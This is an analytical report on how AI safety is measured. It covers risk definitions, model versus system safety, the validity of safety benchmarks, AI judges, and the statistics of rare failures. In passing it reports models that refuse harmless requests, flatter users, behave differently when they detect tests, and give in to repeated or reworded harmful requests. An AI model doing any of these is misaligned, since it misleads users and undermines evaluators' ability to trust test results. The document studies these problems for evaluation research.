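# Measuring AI safety, and why buyers may be unable to value it

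## What does it mean to call an AI system safe?

AI safety evaluation means gathering evidence about the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system might cause. Developers test their own products before release, and government institutes, universities and independent groups also run tests. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system should go on sale and with what restrictions. Buyers could in principle use them to choose the safer of two products, but it is far from clear that they can in practice.

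Most of the debate concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do a wide variety of tasks. At least 700 million people use the leading ones every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). One person asks for help with a covering letter and another asks about chest pain, so a tester has no single use to test.

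An AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or other output. The system includes the model and everything added to it, such as a chat window, content filters, and access to the web or a company's files. People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably, but the difference matters a good deal for safety.

### Harm, hazard and risk

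Engineers defined the basic terms of safety long before chatbots existed. *Safety aspects* (2014), written by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft product standards, gives widely applicable definitions. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as anything that could cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing £1,000 counts as £10. The probability depends on how often people meet the hazard (their exposure), how often something then goes wrong, and whether they can avoid or limit the damage when it does.

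Whether a stepladder is safe depends on who will climb it, what for, and how many falls are too many. The hazard is its height, and the harm might be a broken hip. If one climb in 10,000 ends in a fall, a household that climbs the ladder twice a year can expect a fall every 5,000 years. A decorator who climbs the same ladder twenty times a day, 250 days a year, can expect one every two years. A frail climber is more likely to slip and will probably be hurt more badly.

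ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Whether a risk is tolerable is therefore a matter of judgement that measurement cannot settle. The public often takes "safe" to mean "protected from every hazard", which no product is. ISO and IEC therefore advise drafters to avoid the word where they can and name the purpose instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

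AI developers have not taken this advice, and they use the word more loosely. Bengio and colleagues define the safety of an AI system as the property of being unlikely to cause harm, through either malicious misuse or malfunction. The definition doesn't specify how unlikely harm must be, or who decides. The list of harms has also grown. *Safety aspects* covers bodies, property and the environment, and the list used in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) adds psychological, reputational and financial harm and violations of fundamental rights. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues reviewed 333 sources for *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026) and found that researchers also disagree about whether "safety" refers to harms that society suffers now or to future threats to human existence. Some critics in that literature doubt that current AI can be used safely at all. Two people can therefore agree on every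 test result for a product and still disagree about whether it is safe.

### A property of the model, or of the system in its setting?

Much testing takes place on the model alone, before anyone knows who will use it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that such testing has limited value. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader into opening a malicious link. The email itself is ordinary text that mentions a deadline and asks the recipient to click on something. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too, including marketing. Similarly, a model cannot detect whether an essay it is asked to write is a student's homework. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded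 that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

Safety engineers reached a similar position in a different way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the testing of AI models with the older practice of assessing a product where it will operate. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk from the same robot are the maintenance staff, who mainly need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before approaching it. Engineers do sometimes try to certify a component without knowing its use. One of the three had advised on such a case, an electric motor that a car might carry on one axle or at each wheel. They report that covering every possible arrangement was more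 complex than analysing an actual design; a general-purpose model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

Whether an AI system is safe depends on who uses it as well as where. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested answers to health and money questions from three leading models of that year, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model then rated the answers for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile in view. Without the profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). With it, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability. Adding some of the client's circumstances to the question, as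 a real user might, did not fully close the gap. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because they come from an AI judge that nobody checked against human experts at scale, but the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects.

In a response titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen (2024) wrote that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to make sexual images of children in any setting, because those images are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also limit their case mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents or bias.

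Other evidence strengthens the reply. Developers guard the files that contain a trained model because a thief who copied them would get the model's full abilities without the filters that surrounded it. Researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, and every product built on that model then lacks the knowledge too. Bengio and colleagues point out that when one model powers many applications, a defect in it can reach all of them at once. One of the 2024 essay's examples is also less convincing now. Narayanan and Kapoor played down the help that a chatbot could give a would-be bioterrorist, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models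 would give novices meaningful help.

A fair reading is that the hazard can belong to the model itself, while the risk depends on where the model is used. McDermid and colleagues would not go quite that far, because they would not call an ability to automate cyber-attacks a hazard in the engineering sense. They compare it to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines around it, a single event with far-reaching consequences. On either account, testing the model alone provides useful evidence but cannot establish the risk of a product. An assessment of a product can also become outdated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once somebody connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

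### What testers measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and every model is given the same items. In red-teaming, people search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so the result depends on their skill and patience. A system card is a developer's report on the tests and known risks of a model it has released. Some companies publish a similar document called a "model card".

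These methods serve at least five different purposes, and all five go by the name of safety.

Capability is what a model can do. A high score on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that anyone will ask for it or that an attacker could act on the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to an OpenAI study that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. They argued that finding information is an early step towards a biological weapon, and that the study did not cover whether AI helps anyone obtain a laboratory and reagents. According to *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, existing results from capability tests are specific to one company, limited to one capability, or reported in ways that prevent anyone from combining them into one profile.

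Researchers use "propensity" for what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. A model may know how to deceive but seldom do it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests such tendencies in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Its categories include cyber-attack, biological and chemical risks, and "self-proliferation", which covers behaviour aimed at a model's own survival. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing propensities alongside capabilities, because a capability alone does not reveal how likely harm is, but concedes that the science of both is immature. A propensity score leaves out exposure, which is how often the temptation in the test arises in real use. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish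 between them.

Calling a system safe can also refer to its safeguards, the measures that should stop a capable model from helping people who would misuse it. The usual test is a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards. In the system card for o1, a model from 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than the earlier GPT-4o. Such a result covers only the attacks that testers thought to try. It doesn't cover misuse that requires no jailbreak, such as writing a phishing email, or measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

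Harm in use is presumably the measure closest to what a buyer cares about. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alarms. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. Such evidence is hard to dispute, but it comes only after patients have been exposed, and a clean record is a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. Harm can also be hard to foresee. The harmful effects of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user, surprised most observers, according to *A guide to understanding AI as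 normal technology*, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not materialise.

Finally, an assessor can examine the developer's risk management rather than the product. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. Under its framework, for instance, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses these documents. A good framework may be a sign of a careful company, but it isn't evidence of how a particular model behaves or that the company follows the framework. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well such practices work in the real world.

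Results on these five can differ. A very capable model may have strong safeguards, and a company with an excellent framework may sell a chatbot that flatters its users. A claim that one product is "safer" than another means little unless the seller says which of the five it is based on. Even then, the test may not measure what its name suggests.

### Who buys, and who bears the harm

Consumers choose a chatbot for themselves, often on a free plan, but they count as purchasers here because they pick one product over another. They have the least control over what happens afterwards. An employer can train staff, impose procedures and supply protective equipment, but a household mostly cannot, as ISO/IEC note for products in general. Their guide also singles out vulnerable consumers, who are at greater risk because of their age, literacy or health, or because they cannot get safety information.

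A firm may buy AI for its own staff or build a model into a product it sells, which makes it both a buyer and a seller. The firm can restrict access to the AI and test it on its own work. Public bodies, such as a state hospital or a benefits office, buy on behalf of people who may have no other provider. According to Coldicutt and colleagues, AI in engineered systems, such as transport or energy networks, undergoes far more scrutiny than consumer or general office technology.

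Many of the people an AI system puts at risk did not buy it. The patient did not choose the sepsis tool, and the person who opens the phishing email has no contract with the company whose model wrote it. When someone uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a real woman without her consent, she is harmed even though the customer gets what he paid for. Coldicutt and colleagues add less visible groups, such as a community whose drinking water runs short because of a data centre. Economists call such harms externalities, and even a perfectly informed buyer has little selfish reason to avoid them.

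Two problems follow. The first is whether anyone can measure how much harm an AI system is likely to do, when that harm varies with the user and the setting. The second is whether a consumer, a firm or a public body could use that measurement if it existed, and would choose differently because of it.

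## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Testers can't directly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so they write several hundred such requests and treat the number the model refuses as evidence of that tendency. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and depression. They call the attribute they are trying to measure a construct, and the degree to which a score reflects it construct validity. A written driving test, for example, is a reasonable measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they will drive drunk.

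The usual remedy is to define the construct for a stated purpose before writing the test, and then to check the test against the definition. AI researchers often skip both steps, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), which cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites the same review's finding that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, and safety is probably harder to define than most constructs because even the list of harms is disputed.

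### What the tests cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new examples of a known type of failure, for instance with software that keeps rewriting a jailbreak until one works. Five cover problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, such as poor performance on data unlike a model's training data. Only two could find a failure that nobody had predicted. One of them, which used a language model to write test questions in bulk, uncovered sycophancy.

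Most of the benchmarks are also far simpler than real use. About 68% consist of a single question and answer, so they would miss a user who becomes more desperate over forty messages, or a model that gives in on the tenth attempt. The test items never change in 89% of the benchmarks. Only 72 of the 210 came with a clear statement of the risks they left out.

In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a pass or fail rate, which counts a crude insult and instructions for a nerve agent as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those come with a justification for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. For the other 22, the developers relied on their own judgement or an AI model's ratings, or gave no reason. Without a justified scale, it is hard to know what an improvement means. As Yu and colleagues point out, a fall in a model's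 toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily mean that the harm to its users has halved.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as approximate. The main shares are so lopsided that a few errors would make little difference.

### From refusal rates to exposure

A refusal rate also leaves out exposure. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by the share of real requests that are of that kind:

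exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024 used here only as an illustration. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories follow government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Haiku refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm, so it answered 2.2%. About 5 in every 10,000 WildChat queries concerned self-harm. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.0005 gives 0.000011, or 11 answered self-harm requests per million queries.

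| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates differ by 17 percentage points at most, while the last column varies by a factor of about 1,000.

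The refusal rates above come from the paper's appendix. The table in its main text swaps the rates and results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence appear to be the most common failure. The mistake is visible because the formula, applied to the rates in that table, gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, while the table lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. The main conclusion still holds, because exposure differs by orders of magnitude with either set of rates, but the category with the most exposure is sexual content.

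Yu and colleagues write that the correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but can fail when the categories are combined. In the same data, a simple average of the four categories has Claude 3 Opus refusing 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, refusing 83%. Weighted by prevalence, Opus would answer about 20 such requests per thousand queries and Llama about 14, because Opus answered a larger share of the sexual requests, which are the most common in real use. A buyer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer from the same test answers, depending on how the categories are weighted.

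The weights are rough because WildChat's users may not be typical. An AI model also wrote most of AIR 2024's prompts, so Haiku might refuse real requests more or less often than it refused these. Exposure also leaves out severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal teenager could easily do more harm than a thousand erotic stories.

Yu and colleagues added severity in an example about copyright, on a platform with 1,000 daily users and about 3.6 million queries a year. They assumed that 1% of queries are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted text, that 0.6% of those succeed against GPT-4 Turbo, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these gives an expected legal cost of roughly $10,000 a year. Several of the inputs are weak. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. The award is a typical one,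 and a few awards in the millions would make the average higher. The estimate is useful mainly for showing what someone would have to find out to convert a benchmark score into a sum of money.

Counting exposure across a whole population can also mislead a buyer. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm at about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, largely because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. That total would help a regulator decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot for one child would need the failure rate.

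### One score or several?

Leaderboards often combine results into a single number. Stanford's HELM Safety, for example, averages each model's scores on five benchmarks. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether any part of that average measures a single property. They chose the most promising candidate, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which four of the five benchmarks appear to test.

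On three of the four, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated because nearly every model passes nearly every item, so the scores barely separate the models. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a 2026 study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used AI benchmarks. A saturated test can still reveal an unusually bad model, but it is little help in choosing between the leading ones.

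That left HarmBench, where the pass rate was 67%. Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to find out whether one tendency could explain which models passed which items.

The method gives each model an ability, here its tendency to refuse, and each item a difficulty. An item is difficult if most models comply with it. Each item also has a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong refusers from weak ones. The chance that a model passes an item is

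P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when the discrimination is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

Unlike a simple comparison of scores, the method can separate difficult items from items that test something else. If there is only one ability, a model that refuses the hardest requests should also refuse nearly all the easy ones. But if one model refuses difficult copyright requests and helps with easy cybercrime, while another does the reverse, no single ordering of the models fits both patterns. The formula must then include a second ability.

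Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the pass and fail results, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, a penalty that grows when a prediction is confident and wrong. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time would score 0.693. The best version with one ability scored 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright requests scored 0.258, and it did better in all five splits. The one-ability version typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, and the three-ability version about 77%. Using seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, was hardly any better than using three.

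Much of the difference comes from copyright. A model's ability to refuse direct requests had a correlation of 0.79 with its ability to refuse contextual ones, but only 0.45 with its refusal of copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues sensibly suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it during training. When they removed the copyright items and refitted the formula, the version with two abilities still did better in every split, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293 for one ability, where lower is better). This is strong evidence that copyright does not belong in the same score, but weaker evidence that the remaining items measure more than one thing.

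This could seriously mislead a buyer. A model that reproduced every copyrighted text and refused everything else would pass 298 of the 398 items, or 75%. A model that refused every copyright and contextual request, but helped with half of the direct requests for things like weapons and malware, would also score 75%.

Stewart and colleagues ran a second check on 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. If a single tendency explains the scores, two models that refuse equally well overall should do equally well on each item, whoever built them. Thirteen items failed this check. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item failed. Some apparent differences between the companies may therefore come from combining different kinds of requests into one score, although the separate matching could also have hidden real differences.

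The study has clear limits. The 81 models are not a random sample, and many are closely related models from the same developer. Two AI judges marked every answer, which passed only if both gave it full marks. The results cover one release of one benchmark and do not use HarmBench's original scoring method. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes.

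### Safety or general ability?

A new model may do better on a safety benchmark because it is more capable overall, even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models on safety benchmarks, general capability and the computing power used in training, and found that many safety scores closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper also noted that a benchmark that does not track capability isn't necessarily a good measure of safety.

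More recent work supports part of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They borrowed two ideas from the social sciences. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same concept should agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different concepts should agree less. For example, two thermometers should rank the rooms of a house in the same order from cold to warm, and their rankings should match each other more closely than they match a light meter's.

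They grouped the benchmarks by concept, set aside eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Benchmarks of a capability such as reasoning mostly agreed with each other, but benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often did not. Some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A buyer who consulted two bias benchmarks could easily find a different model ranked first on each.

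For ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the rankings were more closely related to capability than to each other, much as the 2024 paper would suggest. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal), and general ability could not explain that pattern. Whether a safety benchmark mainly measures capability therefore depends on the kind of safety it tests.

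BBQ, a popular test of social bias, shows how a benchmark can measure ability by accident. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

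A safety score can be related to capability and still be accurate. For example, a model that understands medicine better may be less likely to give dangerous advice. But in that case the score adds little information for a buyer who has already compared the models on capability.

Desai and colleagues are cautious about why the safety benchmarks disagree. They assigned the concepts themselves, often from vague descriptions, and "bias" may cover several different problems. They also tested only single-turn tasks and did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons. But the pattern held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so it is unlikely to be specific to one generation.

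### Who marks the answers?

Having people grade thousands of written answers would be slow and expensive, so benchmark developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. HELM Safety uses GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, to grade answers from models that are now much newer.

The accuracy of AI judges seems to depend on the task. According to Yu and colleagues, AIR 2024's judge agreed well with human markers, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In their own test on teenagers' mental health, the AI judge gave the same mark as an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. Most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred something the words did not state. That is worrying for a test about suicide, where people often hint at what they mean.

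Unlike random mistakes, which blur the differences between models, consistent mistakes can create differences that don't exist. Suppose two models refuse every harmful request in different styles, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of the first model's refusals and 5% of the second's. The first model would appear three points safer. Three points could decide the ranking of leading models on a saturated benchmark. Ulurmak and Kurban's survey includes evidence that AI judges may prefer their own output, which could have a similar effect.

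Desai and colleagues found signs of a broader problem. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the use of an AI judge was a better predictor than a shared concept of whether two benchmarks would rank models alike. Some of the agreement between safety tests may therefore come from how they are scored. The effects of judge and concept are hard to separate fully, because AI judges are more common for some concepts than others.

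Automatic marking can also make a benchmark depend on somebody else's product. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language, relies on a scoring service called Perspective API. Branford and Kraft note that the service is about to close, after which nobody will be able to produce new scores the same way.

### What benchmark developers say

Human markers are an imperfect standard too. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One had worked on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He brought his experts together for training and repeated rounds of marking until they agreed enough. Another thought such disagreement was informative, because stereotypes differ between countries, and that a benchmark should record the range of views. Both positions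 are reasonable, but a single safety score can reflect only one answer to each question.

The developers hoped that people would use their benchmarks to compare models and hold companies to account, but they mostly didn't know whether anyone did. One had published a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any company had adopted it. When the developers in industry described how they evaluated deployed products themselves, they talked about red-teaming, user logs and customer feedback, and mentioned no published benchmarks. One developer thought that companies often publicised safety benchmarks as public relations.

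Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that any published question would soon end up in developers' training data, so he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because the work was expensive and brought little reward. Meanwhile, the harms that benchmarks need to cover change. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which older questions would miss.

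Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews and found most of the participants through their own contacts. Some of the team also worked on the HarmBench study, so the two papers are not fully independent. Still, the participants have a professional interest in defending benchmarks, which makes their doubts more credible.

Companies have reasons to game a test as well as to neglect it. Branford and Kraft describe two cases, both involving capability benchmarks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" its Llama 4 results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model before the public knew about the funding. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Neither case proves that companies manipulate safety scores,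 but they would have the same incentive to do so if those scores helped sell products.

### What imperfect benchmarks are good for

Even critics of safety benchmarks want to keep them. Yu and colleagues say that benchmarks have clearly helped to reveal weaknesses in AI systems, and Ulurmak and Kurban call them indispensable. A failed item is often informative even when the overall score is not. If a model explains how to make a chemical weapon, its developer has found a fault to fix, whether or not the benchmark's definition of safety meets the standards of psychological testing. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the test covers a limited set of questions and the judge may mark some answers wrongly.

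Fixed questions also make comparison possible. If two companies test their models in different ways, a difference in the results could come from the tests. Giving both models the same items under the same conditions removes that problem, and repeating the items after an update can show whether a model has become worse. Large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. On HarmBench, closed models averaged 0.78 and open ones 0.51. That gap is unlikely to be noise, but the averages don't show which harms account for it.

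Benchmarks can improve. Early refusal tests gave full marks to a model that refused everything, so researchers built separate tests for over-refusal. One of these, OR-Bench, did well when Desai and colleagues checked it, with results much more closely related to those of other over-refusal tests than to any of the capabilities they compared it with. AIR 2024 still has much room for improvement. Yu and colleagues found that it fully met 7 of the 37 good practices on their checklist and partly met 15. Some of the missing practices, such as reporting a margin of error, would take little effort to add.

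For someone choosing between products today, benchmarks are probably best used for narrow comparisons. Separate results for each kind of harm, with over-refusal shown alongside refusal, are more useful than a combined score or a public grade based on it. A lead of a few points on a saturated test is not a good reason to pay more.

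## How much testing shows that a serious failure is rare?

Suppose a tester holds 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and never gets a dangerous answer. The chatbot may be incapable of giving one, or it may give them so rarely that none appeared in the test. The tester can't tell which from this result alone, but can use it to calculate an upper limit on how common dangerous answers could be.

### The rule of three

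Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes wrong, and assume that the conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

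Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

For 3,000 clean conversations, the ceiling is 0.1%. If a popular product handles 100 million conversations a week, that rate would mean 100,000 dangerous answers every week, and the test can't rule out that many. To lower the ceiling to one dangerous answer a week, the tester would need 300 million clean conversations. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the ceiling to about 0.16%.

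Testers can get a lower ceiling by concentrating on conversations where a particular failure could occur. If self-harm comes up as often as it did in WildChat, 50,000 of the 100 million weekly conversations would be about it. If all 3,000 test conversations were about self-harm and resembled the real ones, the ceiling would be 50 dangerous answers a week, but the testers would have learned nothing about any other subject.

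### Telling two products apart

A buyer usually wants to know which of two products fails less often, and that takes far more testing. Suppose vendor A's chatbot fails in 1 conversation in 10,000 and vendor B's in 2. By the usual standard, a comparison should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference between products that are equally safe. The number of conversations needed with each product is approximately

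n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%.

| Failure rates compared | Conversations needed with each product |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 |

In every row one product fails twice as often as the other, but the testing needed grows about tenfold each time failures become ten times rarer. The last row describes the two vendors. Even 235,000 conversations with each would produce only about 24 failures from A and 47 from B.

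With 3,000 conversations each, the vendors would tie about 48% of the time, usually because neither failed. A would score better 36% of the time, and B, the more dangerous product, 15% of the time. A ranking based on such a test would depend mostly on luck, and since few benchmarks come with a margin of error, a buyer might not realise it.

Giving both products the same questions reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the most favourable case, B fails every question that A fails and an equal number of others. Roughly 80,000 questions would then be enough, which is still about 200 times the size of HarmBench.

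### When trials are not independent

These figures assume that the test conversations are independent and randomly sampled from real ones. AI tests usually meet neither assumption, since they mostly consist of questions written for the purpose. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability always depends on its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

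A model that mishandles one request is likely to mishandle similar ones. Suppose the 3,000 test questions are 30 basic requests, each in 100 different wordings. If the wording made no difference, the tester would have only 30 independent trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. In practice wording makes some difference, so the right figure is between the two.

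Attackers add a further problem because they can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time will therefore probably comply at least once if someone asks 100 times.

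In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, and to 74% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B with few attempts per question, but worse after about 1,000.

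An AI judge marked all these answers, and with 10,000 attempts at each question, even rare marking errors can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of harmless questions would have at least one flagged answer. Its error rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where only 18% of questions had any flagged answer, but it may have been higher on the other models.

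Small changes in wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Qwen2.5-7B had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 45% chance of answering the most dangerous rewording. An attacker who varies the question may therefore need far fewer attempts than the formula implies.

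### What software engineers already knew

Engineers who build aircraft software faced the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

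That requirement is so strict because of the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini cite a similar limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear and projecting the improvement forward doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its faults. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each further improvement takes longer.

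Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failure, should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. More generally, the chance that it survives a further s hours is t/(t + s). If we count conversations instead of hours, 3,000 without a failure would give an even chance of getting through another 3,000, and about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting through another 100 million.

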